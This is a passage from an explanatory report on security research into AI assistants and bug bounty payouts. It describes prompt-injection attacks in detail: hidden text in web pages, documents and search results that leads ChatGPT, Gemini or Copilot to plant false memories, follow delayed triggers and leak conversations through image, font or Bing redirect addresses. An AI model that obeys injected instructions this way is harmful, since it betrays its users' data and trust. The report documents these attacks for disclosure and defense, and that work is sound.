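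The only defense that prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checked each answer for text from the prompt. This result is weaker than it looks because the experiment counted a leak only when an answer contained the secrets or other prompt text word for word, which is also what the filter searched for. An answer in cipher, like the one Zenity got from Copilot, would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which works however the attacker disguises the answer.

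None of these researchers reports a payment for a leaked prompt by itself. The closest case is a bounty Microsoft awarded Rehberger in December 2025, but that was for a flaw that exposed Copilot data to theft, and the tool names only helped him find it. OpenAI's newer safety program may be more open to such reports. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, the program covers outputs that reveal a model's internal reasoning or other confidential information, which could arguably include a system prompt.

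Google's rule is fairer to researchers than Microsoft's, because Google at least pays when a prompt contains something valuable. But researchers can't tell whether a prompt holds secrets until they extract it.

### How a document can write a memory

When OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, Rehberger read the system prompt. It now described a tool called "bio" for saving notes about the user, and it ended with a list of the notes already saved. Each saved memory is therefore added to the system prompt of every later chat. ChatGPT would save a note when a message asked it to remember something, even if the message didn't name the tool.

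Suppose Jonas asks ChatGPT to summarize a welcome letter from his new landlord. The letter contains a hidden instruction to remember that Jonas always uses a moving company called Brightvan. ChatGPT writes the summary and saves a note of this to its memory. A month later, Jonas starts a new chat and asks how to move a piano. ChatGPT receives the note along with his question and suggests calling Brightvan. The letter is not in the new chat, so Jonas has no obvious way to tell where the suggestion came from.

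Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how Rehberger tried this in 2024 with a Google Drive document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document contained a list, and ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory, so he could create dozens at once. He could also delete all the user's saved memories. The web page was harder because ChatGPT read the instructions but did not save anything. He got around this by asking for a picture and a memory in the same instruction, or by telling ChatGPT to save the memory only after a later message. Both methods worked some of the time, which suggested that OpenAI was relying on the model to ignore such instructions and had not blocked the memory tool while ChatGPT was reading untrusted text.

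ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" above its answer, and users could click it to see what had changed. Rehberger wanted ChatGPT to ask for approval before changing memories, or at least before deleting them.

Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that a stranger could change data stored in a user's account. His report might have qualified under the criteria Google had published seven months earlier, which covered prompt injections that change a victim's account and are invisible to the victim. The "Memory updated" notice would have made it arguable whether the injection was invisible. Still, Rehberger had the better case, because the instructions came from someone other than the user and their effect continued after the chat ended.

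### SpAIware

In June 2024, Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report that combined a false memory with a data leak through image addresses. The web version of ChatGPT already checked these addresses, but the macOS and Android apps did not.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* demonstrates an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS that begins when the user asks about a malicious website. Text on the site makes ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory to include an image from the attacker's server in every answer, with the conversation in the image's address. From then on, the app sends the attacker everything the user types and ChatGPT replies, including in new chats. Unlike an ordinary image leak, which ends with the conversation, this one continues until the user finds and deletes the memory.

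The injected text stopped working in July, and Rehberger found a replacement. In September, OpenAI fixed the image leak in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and he presented the attack at a conference on September 20. He thanks OpenAI for the fix but does not mention a reward.

After the fix, websites and documents could still write memories. OpenAI had addressed the data leak described in the second report but had not changed its decision on the first. Stopping the leak first may have been sensible, since a constant leak was the more urgent danger. But an attacker could still plant false facts about the user, and any new way of getting data out of ChatGPT would make the spyware possible again.

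### Tenable's reports on ChatGPT search

Tenable found such a way within months. ChatGPT opens web pages through a second model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories and so can't reveal them to a malicious page. But SearchGPT's answer becomes part of the conversation that ChatGPT reads. Tenable planted text that made SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them. The attack could make ChatGPT save a false memory and leak existing ones.

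An attacker could put the text in a comment under a news article or blog post, so they would not need to own a website. A user would trigger the attack by asking for a summary of the page.

Tenable had trouble reporting this flaw. It asked OpenAI for a security contact on December 23, 2024, and received an automatic reply directing it to Bugcrowd. Tenable said it could not use the platform, without giving a reason in its timeline. On December 30, OpenAI's support replied that the bounty program was "the only way for us to assist you," but a staff member then confirmed that Tenable already had the right address. Tenable sent the full report that day. OpenAI added another person to the conversation on January 3, 2025. Tenable asked for an update six times by March 16, but its timeline records no further response. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025),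 advisory TRA-2025-11, rates the flaw as medium and was published without a fix.

On November 5, 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* listed this flaw as one of seven. Tenable did most of the work on GPT-4o and repeated some of the attacks on GPT-5.

| Finding | What it did | Status in Tenable's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Text in comments | Hijacked SearchGPT when a user asked for a summary | Worked with GPT-5 |
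| Text in search results | Hijacked SearchGPT when a user asked a question | Worked with GPT-5 |
| Prompt in a link | Ran an attacker's prompt when a user clicked | OpenAI added protection by July 2025 |
| Bing tracking links | Got past the check on web addresses | Worked with GPT-5 |
| Conversation injection | Passed instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT | Worked with GPT-5 |
| Hidden text | Kept those instructions off the user's screen | Worked with GPT-5 |
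| Memory injection | Made the attack continue in later chats | Shown with GPT-4o, no fix stated |

To test the attack through search results, the researchers created a website about their team, which they called the LLM Ninjas. The site displayed malicious text only when SearchGPT visited. Asking ChatGPT about the team was enough to trigger the attack. No other site was likely to compete for that question, so the test does not show how easily an attacker could get a site into the results for a popular question.

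Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes a way to get data out of ChatGPT through Bing's tracking links. OpenAI's address check always approved bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the sites they list. An attacker cannot add a secret to one of these links, so the researchers had Bing list a page for each letter of the alphabet and leaked the secret one letter at a time. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had improved its check, but the bypass is part of an attack that Tenable showed working with GPT-5.

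OpenAI was much more responsive about the prompts in links. One of Tenable's example links told ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that rule in its memory. Tenable reported the flaw on April 15, 2025, and OpenAI released a fix to all users by April 30. Tenable found on May 6 that the problem remained, and OpenAI asked it for ideas two days later. The final protection checks which site a visitor came from before submitting a prompt automatically. A stranger's text in a search answer has no equivalent marker for a web page to check. OpenAI may have responded more readily to the link flaw because it was rated high severity and was fairly simple to fix in the web page's code.

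Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven vulnerabilities, but it doesn't give the final status of each or confirm that OpenAI fixed the memory injection.

While working on ZombieAgent, Radware found that OpenAI had since restricted the use of memory with other tools. ChatGPT could no longer save a memory in a chat where it had used a connector, so a malicious email could not plant one directly. It also would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But it could still read its memory and then use a connector, so Radware used a shared file to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to look up a certain email before every answer and follow the instructions in it. The web addresses were in the email, so the second restriction did not apply.

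Radware also showed that a false memory could be dangerous without leaking any data. Radware altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice. OpenAI later fixed the problems Radware reported, but stricter checks on web addresses would not have prevented this kind of harmful advice.

### Memory in Gemini and Copilot

Google had tried to keep Gemini from using sensitive tools while it processed emails or shared documents. In 2025, Rehberger got around this restriction and planted long-term memories, as OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports. In such cases, he usually plants an instruction for the assistant to act only when the user next says something like "yes." Because the action then follows a new message from the user, it can appear to be the user's own request.

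Google's AI bounty program, which opened that October, has a category for this kind of result. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* calls it "context manipulation," meaning lasting changes to an AI environment made with little user involvement. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections as out of scope, so a researcher presumably has to show that the change lasts, not just that Gemini obeyed the text.

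Rehberger used the same delay against Microsoft 365 Copilot. He hid instructions in a biography of Albert Einstein and asked Copilot for a summary, which ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. Answering either "yes" or "no" made Copilot save a memory containing the attacker's instruction to respond to any password or code by displaying a small web page. The page used a font from the attacker's server, with the secret in the font's address. Copilot removed ordinary images from such pages but not the font, which the browser requested automatically.

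Rehberger reported the font leak to Microsoft on October 16, 2025 and the complete attack on November 19. Microsoft told him it had fixed the memory part on December 6, paid the bounty on December 17, and closed the leak on March 5, 2026, as CVE-2026-24299. Embrace The Red does not give the amount. Rehberger suspects the memory fix consisted of better training and filtering. He would rather have assistants propose a memory than save one the user did not ask for. He also criticizes Microsoft for turning memory on by default in companies without recording changes in its audit logs. Without those records, an employer that discovers a false memory would have trouble working out when it appeared or which document it came from.

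The consumer version of Copilot had a similar flaw, which Microsoft also reported as fixed on December 6. That same month, Varonis told Microsoft that a web page could still write to this version's memory when a user asked for a summary. The fix may not have covered web pages, since Rehberger had used uploaded files, or Varonis may have found wording that the filter missed. In one Varonis demonstration, a planted memory made Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless.

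Microsoft patched the flaws in Varonis' report on August 18, 2026, about eight months after receiving it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and says that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. Varonis points out that changing a password or logging out of every device does not remove a planted memory, so the user has to delete it in Copilot's memory settings.

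## Have assistants shown one user's data to another?

A service can also show one user's data to another by mistake, without an attacker. OpenAI confirmed that this happened in ChatGPT in March 2023. Later reports are harder to judge because the model may have invented the data.

### The fault of March 2023

ChatGPT keeps many users' data on the same machines. After the server identifies a user by the access token in their request, every step that fetches data, such as old chats or uploaded files, must fetch only that user's data.

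The March 2023 failure involved a different cache from the one Nagli exploited. OpenAI's server kept users' details in this cache so that it did not have to query the main database for every request. According to OpenAI, the server held a set of connections to the cache open, reused them, and took replies from each connection in the order they arrived.

Suppose the server requests Ana's chat titles but cancels the request before reading the reply. The reply stays in the connection, so when the server next uses that connection to request Ben's titles, it reads Ana's. Most of these mix-ups only caused an error, because the leftover data was not the expected type. But when both requests were for chat titles, the type matched, so ChatGPT displayed the wrong user's titles.

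At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge of canceled requests. Over the next nine hours, a subscriber who opened the subscription page might have seen another subscriber's name, email and payment addresses, card type, expiration date and last four card digits. OpenAI also sent some confirmation emails to the wrong people. It estimated that the details of 1.2 percent of the Plus subscribers active in those nine hours may have been exposed, but believed that very few people's details actually reached anyone else.

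OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. This was an incident rather than a bounty report. It was easy to recognize as a leak because the titles came straight from storage, so a model could not have made them up.

### Other places where the separation can fail

Portkey's *Cache Collision (Now Resolved)* (2025) reports a bug in the company's gateway, software that passes requests from many applications to AI models. For some hours that July, the gateway mixed up stored answers. The mix-ups did not cross cache partitions or reach other accounts. If an application served thousands of users through a single account, those users would have had less protection from seeing each other's answers, unless its developers had divided their own part of the cache.

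File search can also expose one user's data to another. Many assistants split an uploaded file into passages, convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and search for the passages closest in meaning to the user's question. Suppose Ana and Ben have both uploaded their leases, and Ben asks whether he may keep a dog. Ana's lease may match the question better than his own, so only a filter on the owner's identity keeps it out of the results. If one route into the search skips the filter, the model receives Ana's lease and uses it to answer Ben. The model can't reliably detect this error, so Bugcrowd's own AI features use a separate service to check the user's permissions before any data reaches the model.

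A service can also send one user's answer to another. According to cside's *AI API security* (2026), some customers of Anthropic's API said that on June 5, 2026, they received what looked like answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic's status page listed "elevated errors on many Claude models" for about three hours, which can cover anything from timeouts to garbled replies. cside, which sells browser security, thinks the reports fit a shared cache or connection that returned the wrong answer, but notes that Anthropic had not confirmed any exposure. The model could also have invented the answers.

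Researchers can rule out that an assistant made up the data when they can trigger the fault themselves. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reports that Check Point found that the environments in which ChatGPT runs code could exchange messages across accounts through descriptions attached to software packages on an internal service. An instruction planted in, for example, a shared conversation or a custom GPT made the victim's session check those descriptions for a command, carry it out and leave the result for the attacker. In the demonstration, the attacker received data from the victim's Gmail. OpenAI confirmed that it had since shut down the service.

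In a test like this, the researchers can set up both accounts and compare one account's output with the data they entered in the other. This also applies to a flaw in Google's Bard assistant that let a user get a description of someone else's image. A person who comes across a stranger's data during ordinary use doesn't have the original to compare it with.

### Uzonyi's medical record

ChatGPT produced an apparent medical record that led to a $2,000 reward for Uzonyi. His first report described a broken access control, meaning that a server returns a record without checking who owns it. The Bugcrowd reviewer could not reproduce this and closed the report. OpenAI later reopened the case, and Uzonyi says the same evidence then received a more thorough review. The page Bugcrowd published in August 2026 leaves out his prompts and every detail that could identify a patient, so outsiders cannot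 repeat what he did.

OpenAI acknowledged much less than the report's title claims. It accepted that Uzonyi had received unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to his conversation, and it acknowledged the underlying fault, which it had fixed. It did not confirm that the information was real, that it was medical or personal, or that it belonged to another user.

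All of these claims come from Uzonyi, who sometimes wrongly presents them as OpenAI's findings. He states in one passage that OpenAI checked his report by comparing the output with its internal logs, but later calls this an unconfirmed inference. His main evidence is the content of the output, which included diagnostic details, file structures and specific timelines. He concedes that no outsider could have verified it.

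Uzonyi offers two guesses about the cause. One involves a cache. When many requests begin with the same text, a provider can store the model's calculations for that text and reuse them. If the server picked up the wrong calculations, the model would continue from a stranger's text. Uzonyi cites research in which attackers reconstructed other people's prompts by measuring how quickly the system responded, since a fast response can mean that the text was already in the cache. As he acknowledges, this is a different kind of leak, since the attackers deduced the text from the timing rather than seeing the model print it.

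His other guess is that a file search skipped its ownership filter. This seems more plausible, because what he saw looked more like an uploaded file than a chat. But a model can also imitate the layout of a file, and he ran no repeated tests to tell the two causes apart.

OpenAI's critical rating suggests that it found a serious fault, since it would hardly have given that rating to a harmless invention. The rating is weaker evidence that the record was real, because OpenAI may have rated what the fault could expose in general, not what it exposed to Uzonyi. A fault can also cause a model to invent things, as the researcher known as requilence had discovered a year earlier.

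### An empty request and a company report

requilence was using an OpenAI model that turns recordings into text, not ChatGPT's ordinary chat. Recordings close to the limit of 1,500 seconds sometimes came back as fluent text on unrelated subjects, in various languages. requilence had reported this by email because Bugcrowd's terms restricted disclosure. With still no human reply, requilence published a warning on July 15, 2025, and OpenAI's security team answered the next day.

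The warning argued that the text could not be a hallucination, meaning something the model had made up. The answers began like proper replies and sometimes referred to a question. One analyzed the finances of an obscure company, which requilence later identified as Kazakh. When requilence asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it replied that it did not have the company's financial statements. requilence took this as proof that the text came from a real user's session with web search on.

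None of this shows whether the answers were leaked or invented. Models are trained on conversations, so an invented answer will also read like one side of a conversation. The test with ChatGPT compared two different situations. A model asked directly about a company's accounts may decline because its developers have trained it to do so when it lacks the information, whereas a model already partway through a financial report has no question to decline and will tend to supply figures. The argument for a leak also assumed that the figures were real, but when requilence checked them against public filings and press reports, they did not match, and most were suspiciously round, such as 17,000,000.

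OpenAI traced the text to a bug in how it handled long recordings. Its software divides audio into tokens, the small units that a model processes. When a recording produced too many tokens, the software discarded the whole recording instead of just the excess, so the model received an empty request. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. When the request is empty, it starts with a more or less random token and continues from there. If that token is in Cyrillic, the result may well be a report about a company in Kazakhstan. OpenAI pointed out that anyone can see the same behavior by sending an empty request to an open-source model.

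requilence accepted the explanation and apologized for calling the text a leak. The false figures are less decisive than they seem, because an answer leaked from someone else's chat could have contained invented figures too. The better reason to believe OpenAI is that an empty request explains why the trouble began near the length limit and why the subjects and languages varied.

The same explanation might apply to *Security Flaw in OpenAI GPT-4.1 Exposes Other User Files (or hallucination)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. In each new thread, the developer received a different document that they had never uploaded. The developer took this variety as confirmation of a leak, but a model that receives no file could also invent a new one each time. The developer also says some of the content, such as emails, turned out to be real. That is better evidence against invention, although models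 sometimes reproduce real text from their training data.

### What the vendor can check

A private detail in an answer may therefore be invented, memorized from training data or taken from another user's session. Proof that the detail is true rules out only invention. To find the source, the vendor has to check its logs for the input the model received, and also check whether the service delivered an answer generated for someone else. If the other person's record was in the input, or the answer was meant for another user, the service leaked it. Otherwise, the model produced the record itself.

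Users of the code editor Cursor reported several apparent leaks in 2026, and Cursor's staff defended the product with arguments of varying strength. In the forum thread *Cross-session content leakage*, a Windows user had asked about a serial port and received Mac file paths and output from unrelated commands. Staff pointed out that every unfamiliar path had led to a "file not found" error. That doesn't rule out a leak, because the agent was running its commands on the user's own computer, where another person's files would also be missing. Staff had much stronger evidence from tracing the request, which showed that it ran on one machine, for one user, with no other sessions mixed in.

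In *Foreign code in agent response*, an answer about one programming framework turned into a tutorial for another. Staff said the logs tied the whole chat to the user's account and no other. That doesn't necessarily establish where the text came from, but the tutorial was generic, so the model more likely made it up. Staff invited the user to report anything that clearly did not look generated, "like real private data."

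Another user, canardleteer, soon made a much more specific report. *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed* describes an agent that was working on an English-language project on Linux when it began looking for a Chinese project in the folders of a Mac user called "pcy." When staff first asked for the conversation's identifier, they ruled out a leak in the same reply. They later argued, correctly, that models can invent very specific names and file paths. But if specific details cannot count as evidence, the earlier invitation to look out for them was of little use.

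canardleteer had also questioned the model, which argued that a real-looking username was too specific for pure invention. The model could not see the server's records, so its opinion was only more generated text. A list of the agent's actions was more useful. It showed that the Mac folders first appeared in the model's own commands, not in search results, but it could not show what Cursor's servers had sent to the model. Cursor opened a ticket, and canardleteer later wrote that no one had followed up.

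Logs can be missing, too. canardleteer had not turned on data sharing, and staff asked users to switch off privacy mode before trying to reproduce the problem. Users who worry most about exposure may therefore leave little evidence of it. A log can also repeat the server's mistake. If the server wrongly links Ana's titles to Ben's account, it may record that Ben received his own titles. After the 2023 fault, OpenAI had to combine several data sources to identify the people affected, and it improved its logging to detect further mix-ups.

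Uzonyi recommends that vendors regularly run automatic tests of whether one account can retrieve another's data. If a vendor creates the data in the test accounts itself, it will recognize any that leaks. These tests should catch a missing filter, but they could easily miss a fault that occurs only in narrow conditions, as OpenAI said this one did.

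## How much have vendors paid for AI findings?

Uzonyi's $2,000 reward is public because Bugcrowd published his report, but most rewards stay private. Google and Microsoft publish yearly totals that include private rewards. Google paid about $890,000 for AI findings in 2025, roughly 5 percent of all its bounties that year. Microsoft paid about as much as Google across all bounties, but its review for the year to June 2025 gives no separate figure for AI.

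### Totals for all products

The table covers flaws of every kind, most of them unrelated to AI. Google's figures are for calendar years, and Microsoft's are for years running from July to June. A valid report here is one that qualified for a reward, and a dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Company and period | Total paid | People paid | Valid reports | AI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
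| Google, 2023 | $10 million | 632 | – | – |
| Google, 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 | – | $55,000 to $142,000 |
| Google, 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | – | $890,000 |
| Microsoft, year to mid-2023 | $13.8 million | Over 345 | – | – |
| Microsoft, year to June 2024 | $16.6 million | 343 | – | – |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $17 million | 344 | 1,469 | – |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Over $20 million | 562 | 2,531 | – |

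The Google totals come from Heise's news report *Google*, and the AI figures for 2024 come from Google's own review of that year. Microsoft's earliest total in the table is from Microsoft (2023), and the next is from SecurityWeek. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* adds the number of people who shared that second total and the number of valid reports for the following year. Microsoft's latest figures are from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026).

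Google's average payment per person rose from about $17,900 in 2024 to $22,900 in 2025, while Microsoft's fell from about $49,400 to $35,600 in its latest year. Few researchers earn close to these averages. More than 100 people shared $3.7 million for flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. The top researcher earned $811,000, nearly as much as Google paid everyone for AI findings.

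More than half of the $5.3 million increase in Google's bounty payments in 2025 came from its cloud program. Google opened this separate program in October 2024 and paid just over $500,000 through it by the end of that year, then more than $3.5 million in 2025. Some of that growth may not be new spending, since Google presumably paid for cloud flaws through other programs before. AI findings account for about 15 percent of the total increase.

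### Google's $890,000

News reports differ on what the $890,000 covers. SecurityWeek attributes all of it to the AI program that Google opened in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* and Heise treat it as the total for AI findings across the year, only part of which was paid through the new program.

The dates suggest that Heise and TechRadar are right to treat $890,000 as Google's total for AI findings in 2025. Google had already paid more than $400,000 for AI reports at a hacking event in Tokyo that April, six months before the new program existed. If the program alone had paid $890,000, the year's total would have been at least $1.29 million, and none of the three reports gives a figure that high. SecurityWeek's wording could still be correct if Google now counts its earlier AI payments under the new program. In either case, $890,000 is the best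 figure for the year's AI findings, and it is 5.2 percent of what Google paid in bug bounties that year.

Reports differ on how much the new program paid. TechRadar gives $350,000 and Heise $390,000, apparently because one of them miscopied the figure. This is between 2.0 and 2.3 percent of Google's total, from a program that was open for less than three months. Multiplying by four would not give a reliable estimate for a full year, because the program opened alongside a hacking event in Mexico City whose targets included AI, and some of the event's rewards may have gone through it.

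Comparing this with 2024 is harder because Google did not publish an AI total for that calendar year. Its review lists more than 150 reports and $55,000 in rewards for the "first year of AI bounties," which began in October 2023. It also lists a live event on products built on language models, which produced 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards. Together these come to $142,000, or 1.2 percent of Google's total bounty payments for 2024. But the review lists this event apart from the two it places in 2024, so it may have happened earlier. AI payments grew at least sixfold in 2025, and perhaps as much as sixteenfold if the event is excluded.

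Google's abuse program, which still covered AI reports in 2024, paid just over $290,000 in total that year. Even if all of that had gone to AI findings, the 2025 figure would be three times as large. Payments for AI findings therefore did grow, although nearly half of the 2025 money came from the Tokyo event alone.

Another Google figure doesn't match the other payouts. When the AI program opened, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had by then earned more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. But the Tokyo event, the earlier event and the first year's ordinary rewards already add up to more than $540,000. Google may have left out some event money or not finished paying it. This discrepancy makes $430,000 a poor baseline for measuring later growth.

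It is also unclear which flaws Google counts as AI findings. Its Android program rewarded researchers for flaws in the phone version of Gemini, including ways to get past the lock screen. Its Chrome program now has reward categories for the browser's AI features. Rewards for such flaws may be counted in the $890,000, in the Android and Chrome totals, or in both.

The 5 percent is a share of money, and AI's share of reports could be quite different. The AI program's top reward is $20,000 before bonuses, while Google pays up to $250,000 for the most serious attack on Chrome. The total also omits jailbreaks and other reports that the program excludes. A small AI share is therefore weak evidence that Google's AI products have few flaws.

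### Live hacking events

At Google's bugSWAT events and Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, invited researchers attack chosen products for a few days, often with the company's engineers in the room. The companies publish how many reports they received and how much they paid for each event, so these are some of the few payout figures tied to particular products.

| Event | Main targets | Reports filed | Paid | Average per report filed |
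|---|---|---|---|---|
| bugSWAT Tokyo, April 2025 | AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | $5,700 |
| bugSWAT Sunnyvale, June 2025 | Cloud | 130 | $1.6 million | $12,300 |
| bugSWAT Las Vegas, August 2025 | Not stated | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| bugSWAT Mexico City, October 2025 | AI, Android and cloud | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |
| Zero Day Quest 2025 | Copilot and cloud | Over 600 | Over $1.6 million | $2,700 |
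| Zero Day Quest 2026 | Cloud and AI | About 700 | $2.3 million | $3,300 |

Google published the figures for its four events. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) gives the figures for Microsoft's first event, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* gives those for 2026. The averages are simple divisions, and they are approximate where a company gives a figure as "over" some amount.

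These averages may understate the typical reward for a real flaw, because some filed reports may be duplicates or wrong. In 2025, researchers filed 192 reports with Google's program for open-source software, and Google rewarded 62 of them with about $327,000 in total. That is about $1,700 per report filed but $5,300 per report rewarded. Heise and TechRadar call the 70 Tokyo reports "valid," whereas Google's review counts them as filed. If only half of them were valid, the average for a valid AI report would be about $11,400, close to the figure for cloud reports in Sunnyvale.

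Microsoft's event probably had more reports that earned little or nothing. Its qualifying round was open to far more people than the live event, and Microsoft counts both rounds together. According to SecurityWeek, participants found about 80 high-impact flaws in 2026, or roughly one for every nine reports. The other reports may have been less serious, duplicates or invalid.

Vendors have paid much less than the prizes they advertised. Microsoft offered up to $4 million in 2025 and paid 40 percent of it, then offered $5 million in 2026 and paid 46 percent. A vendor pays out the full prize pool only if researchers find enough qualifying flaws.

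Event totals can also grow after the event ends. SecurityWeek first reported $458,000 for the 107 reports from Mexico City. Google later reported $566,000 "to date" in its review for the same number of reports, an increase of nearly a quarter. Comparing one event's first announcement with another's final figure could therefore make slow payment look like a difference in what the researchers found.

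The yearly totals already include the event money, so adding the two would count it twice. SecurityWeek confirms this for the 2025 Zero Day Quest, and eSecurity Planet for the 2026 event. Google paid about $2.9 million at its four events, or 17 percent of its 2025 total. The Sunnyvale, Las Vegas and Mexico City events account for only $2.5 million of that, although TechRadar attributes almost the same sum to those three as Google paid at all four.

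### Microsoft's unknown AI share

Microsoft pays for AI findings through several programs. Copilot has its own, and Microsoft's review for the year to June 2025 mentions a new AI award category in the program for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, its business software. Zero Day Quest covers both Copilot and cloud services. To calculate a total for AI, Microsoft would have to decide how to count attacks like SearchLeak, which required both manipulating Copilot and using a Bing server that would fetch any address.

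Microsoft has tried to attract AI reports. It doubled all Copilot rewards for the first Zero Day Quest and kept them doubled afterwards. It also began to pay for moderate flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, and extended that program to Copilot in WhatsApp and Telegram. Each of these changes can raise total payouts even if Copilot's security stays the same. For example, if researchers found ten Copilot flaws a year and earned $5,000 for each, doubling the rewards would raise the yearly total from $50,000 to $100,000.

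Copilot rewards are still small by Microsoft's standards. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* lists a maximum of $30,000 for Copilot, compared with $100,000 for cloud services and $250,000 for software that runs on customers' own machines. As at Google, AI findings could account for a larger share of Microsoft's bug reports than of its payouts.

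In the latest year, the number of valid reports rose 72 percent and the number of paid researchers rose 63 percent, but total payments rose only about 18 percent. The average payment per report fell by almost a third, from $11,600 to $7,900, so researchers earned less on average even though they sent slightly more valid reports each (4.5, up from 4.3).

One possible reason is a change in the rules. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* announced that a critical flaw affecting any of the company's online services would qualify for a reward, even if the faulty code belonged to another company or an open-source project. New services now qualify as soon as they are released. Previously, each service had its own list of what qualified, so a researcher who found a flaw in a new AI product might have had no program to send it to.

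According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the wider rules brought in more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in rewards, about $2,700 per report. Without those reports, the average reward for the year would have been about $8,600, still well below the previous year's $11,600. The wider rules explain only about a fifth of the fall in the average reward and less than a third of the increase in reports.

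Microsoft attributes part of the rise in submissions to AI tools, and ITPro notes that the rise was most visible in the second half of the year. eSecurity Planet suggests that these tools let more people find simple flaws, which earn smaller rewards. The numbers fit that explanation, but they also fit a shift toward products with lower rewards, or more reports of moderate flaws. Without a breakdown by product and severity, outsiders cannot separate these causes.

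### OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne

OpenAI publishes what it is willing to pay, which is different from what it has paid. The few rewards that have become public, such as Harel's and Uzonyi's, are a poor basis for estimating the program's average, because researchers are more likely to write about an unusual attack than a routine one.

Anthropic's public count of the flaws Claude has found in other people's software does not show how much the company has paid for reports of flaws in Claude.

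HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's program, publishes yearly statistics in the *Hacker-Powered Security Report*. A platform can see reports to many companies, so its figures could in principle show trends that a single vendor's figures could not. But HackerOne also sells AI testing. Its guide *Securing the Future of AI* lists Anthropic as a customer and describes security teams as "struggling to stay ahead of emerging threats."

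A platform's count of AI reports may be accurate, but a rise in it doesn't necessarily mean that AI products have become less secure. The count can also rise because more researchers are testing the products or because more customers have added an AI product to their programs. A platform's payouts can't be added to the vendors' totals, because a reward that Anthropic pays through HackerOne would then count twice.

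### When AI finds the flaw

Bounties for flaws found with AI are easy to confuse with bounties for flaws in AI products. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) describes a payment of the first kind, made to the security company XBOW. XBOW's researchers used an OpenAI model to build a full-chain attack on Chrome in six days. A full-chain attack combines several flaws to get past all of the browser's layers of protection.

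The reward belongs with Google's payments for ordinary browser flaws. It equals 28 percent of everything Google paid for AI findings in 2025, so including it would substantially inflate that total. It may not be a record, since Google had already paid $250,000 for attacks on Chrome the year before.

AI tools have also produced many worthless reports. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge of AI-written submissions, some of which described flaws that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until 2027 (Uko, 2026, *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*). The invalid reports had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

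This program rewarded about one report in three in 2025. If the number of reports doubled and all the new ones were invalid, it would reward about one in six, even though researchers had found just as many real flaws. A falling acceptance rate can therefore result from worse reports rather than better software or stricter reviewers. The pause, which closed the program to these reports for the last three months of 2026, will also lower that year's total.

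Payout totals leave out the cost of reviewing invalid reports, which earn nothing but still have to be read. For a small project, this can be the main cost of running a bounty program. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source tool curl, ended its program in 2026 after receiving dozens of reports that contained no real vulnerability, according to ITPro. In July 2026, GitHub split its program into a public and a private one, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

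Google has changed its report requirements as well as its payouts. It now prefers short reports with a working demonstration of the flaw because, it says, AI has made long, detailed write-ups "effortless" to produce (quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). The change should help reviewers, although they may have to run a prompt injection several times to confirm it.

Google also cut many of its Chrome rewards in 2026, some to a tenth of their former size according to researchers, and began to phase out bonuses it had introduced the year before. It still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, SecurityWeek reports. If that happens, the increase will come from more rewards or a different mix of flaws. OpenAI, by contrast, more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings in November 2026, according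 to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Its payouts from before and after that change will not be comparable.

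## What share of findings is specific to AI?

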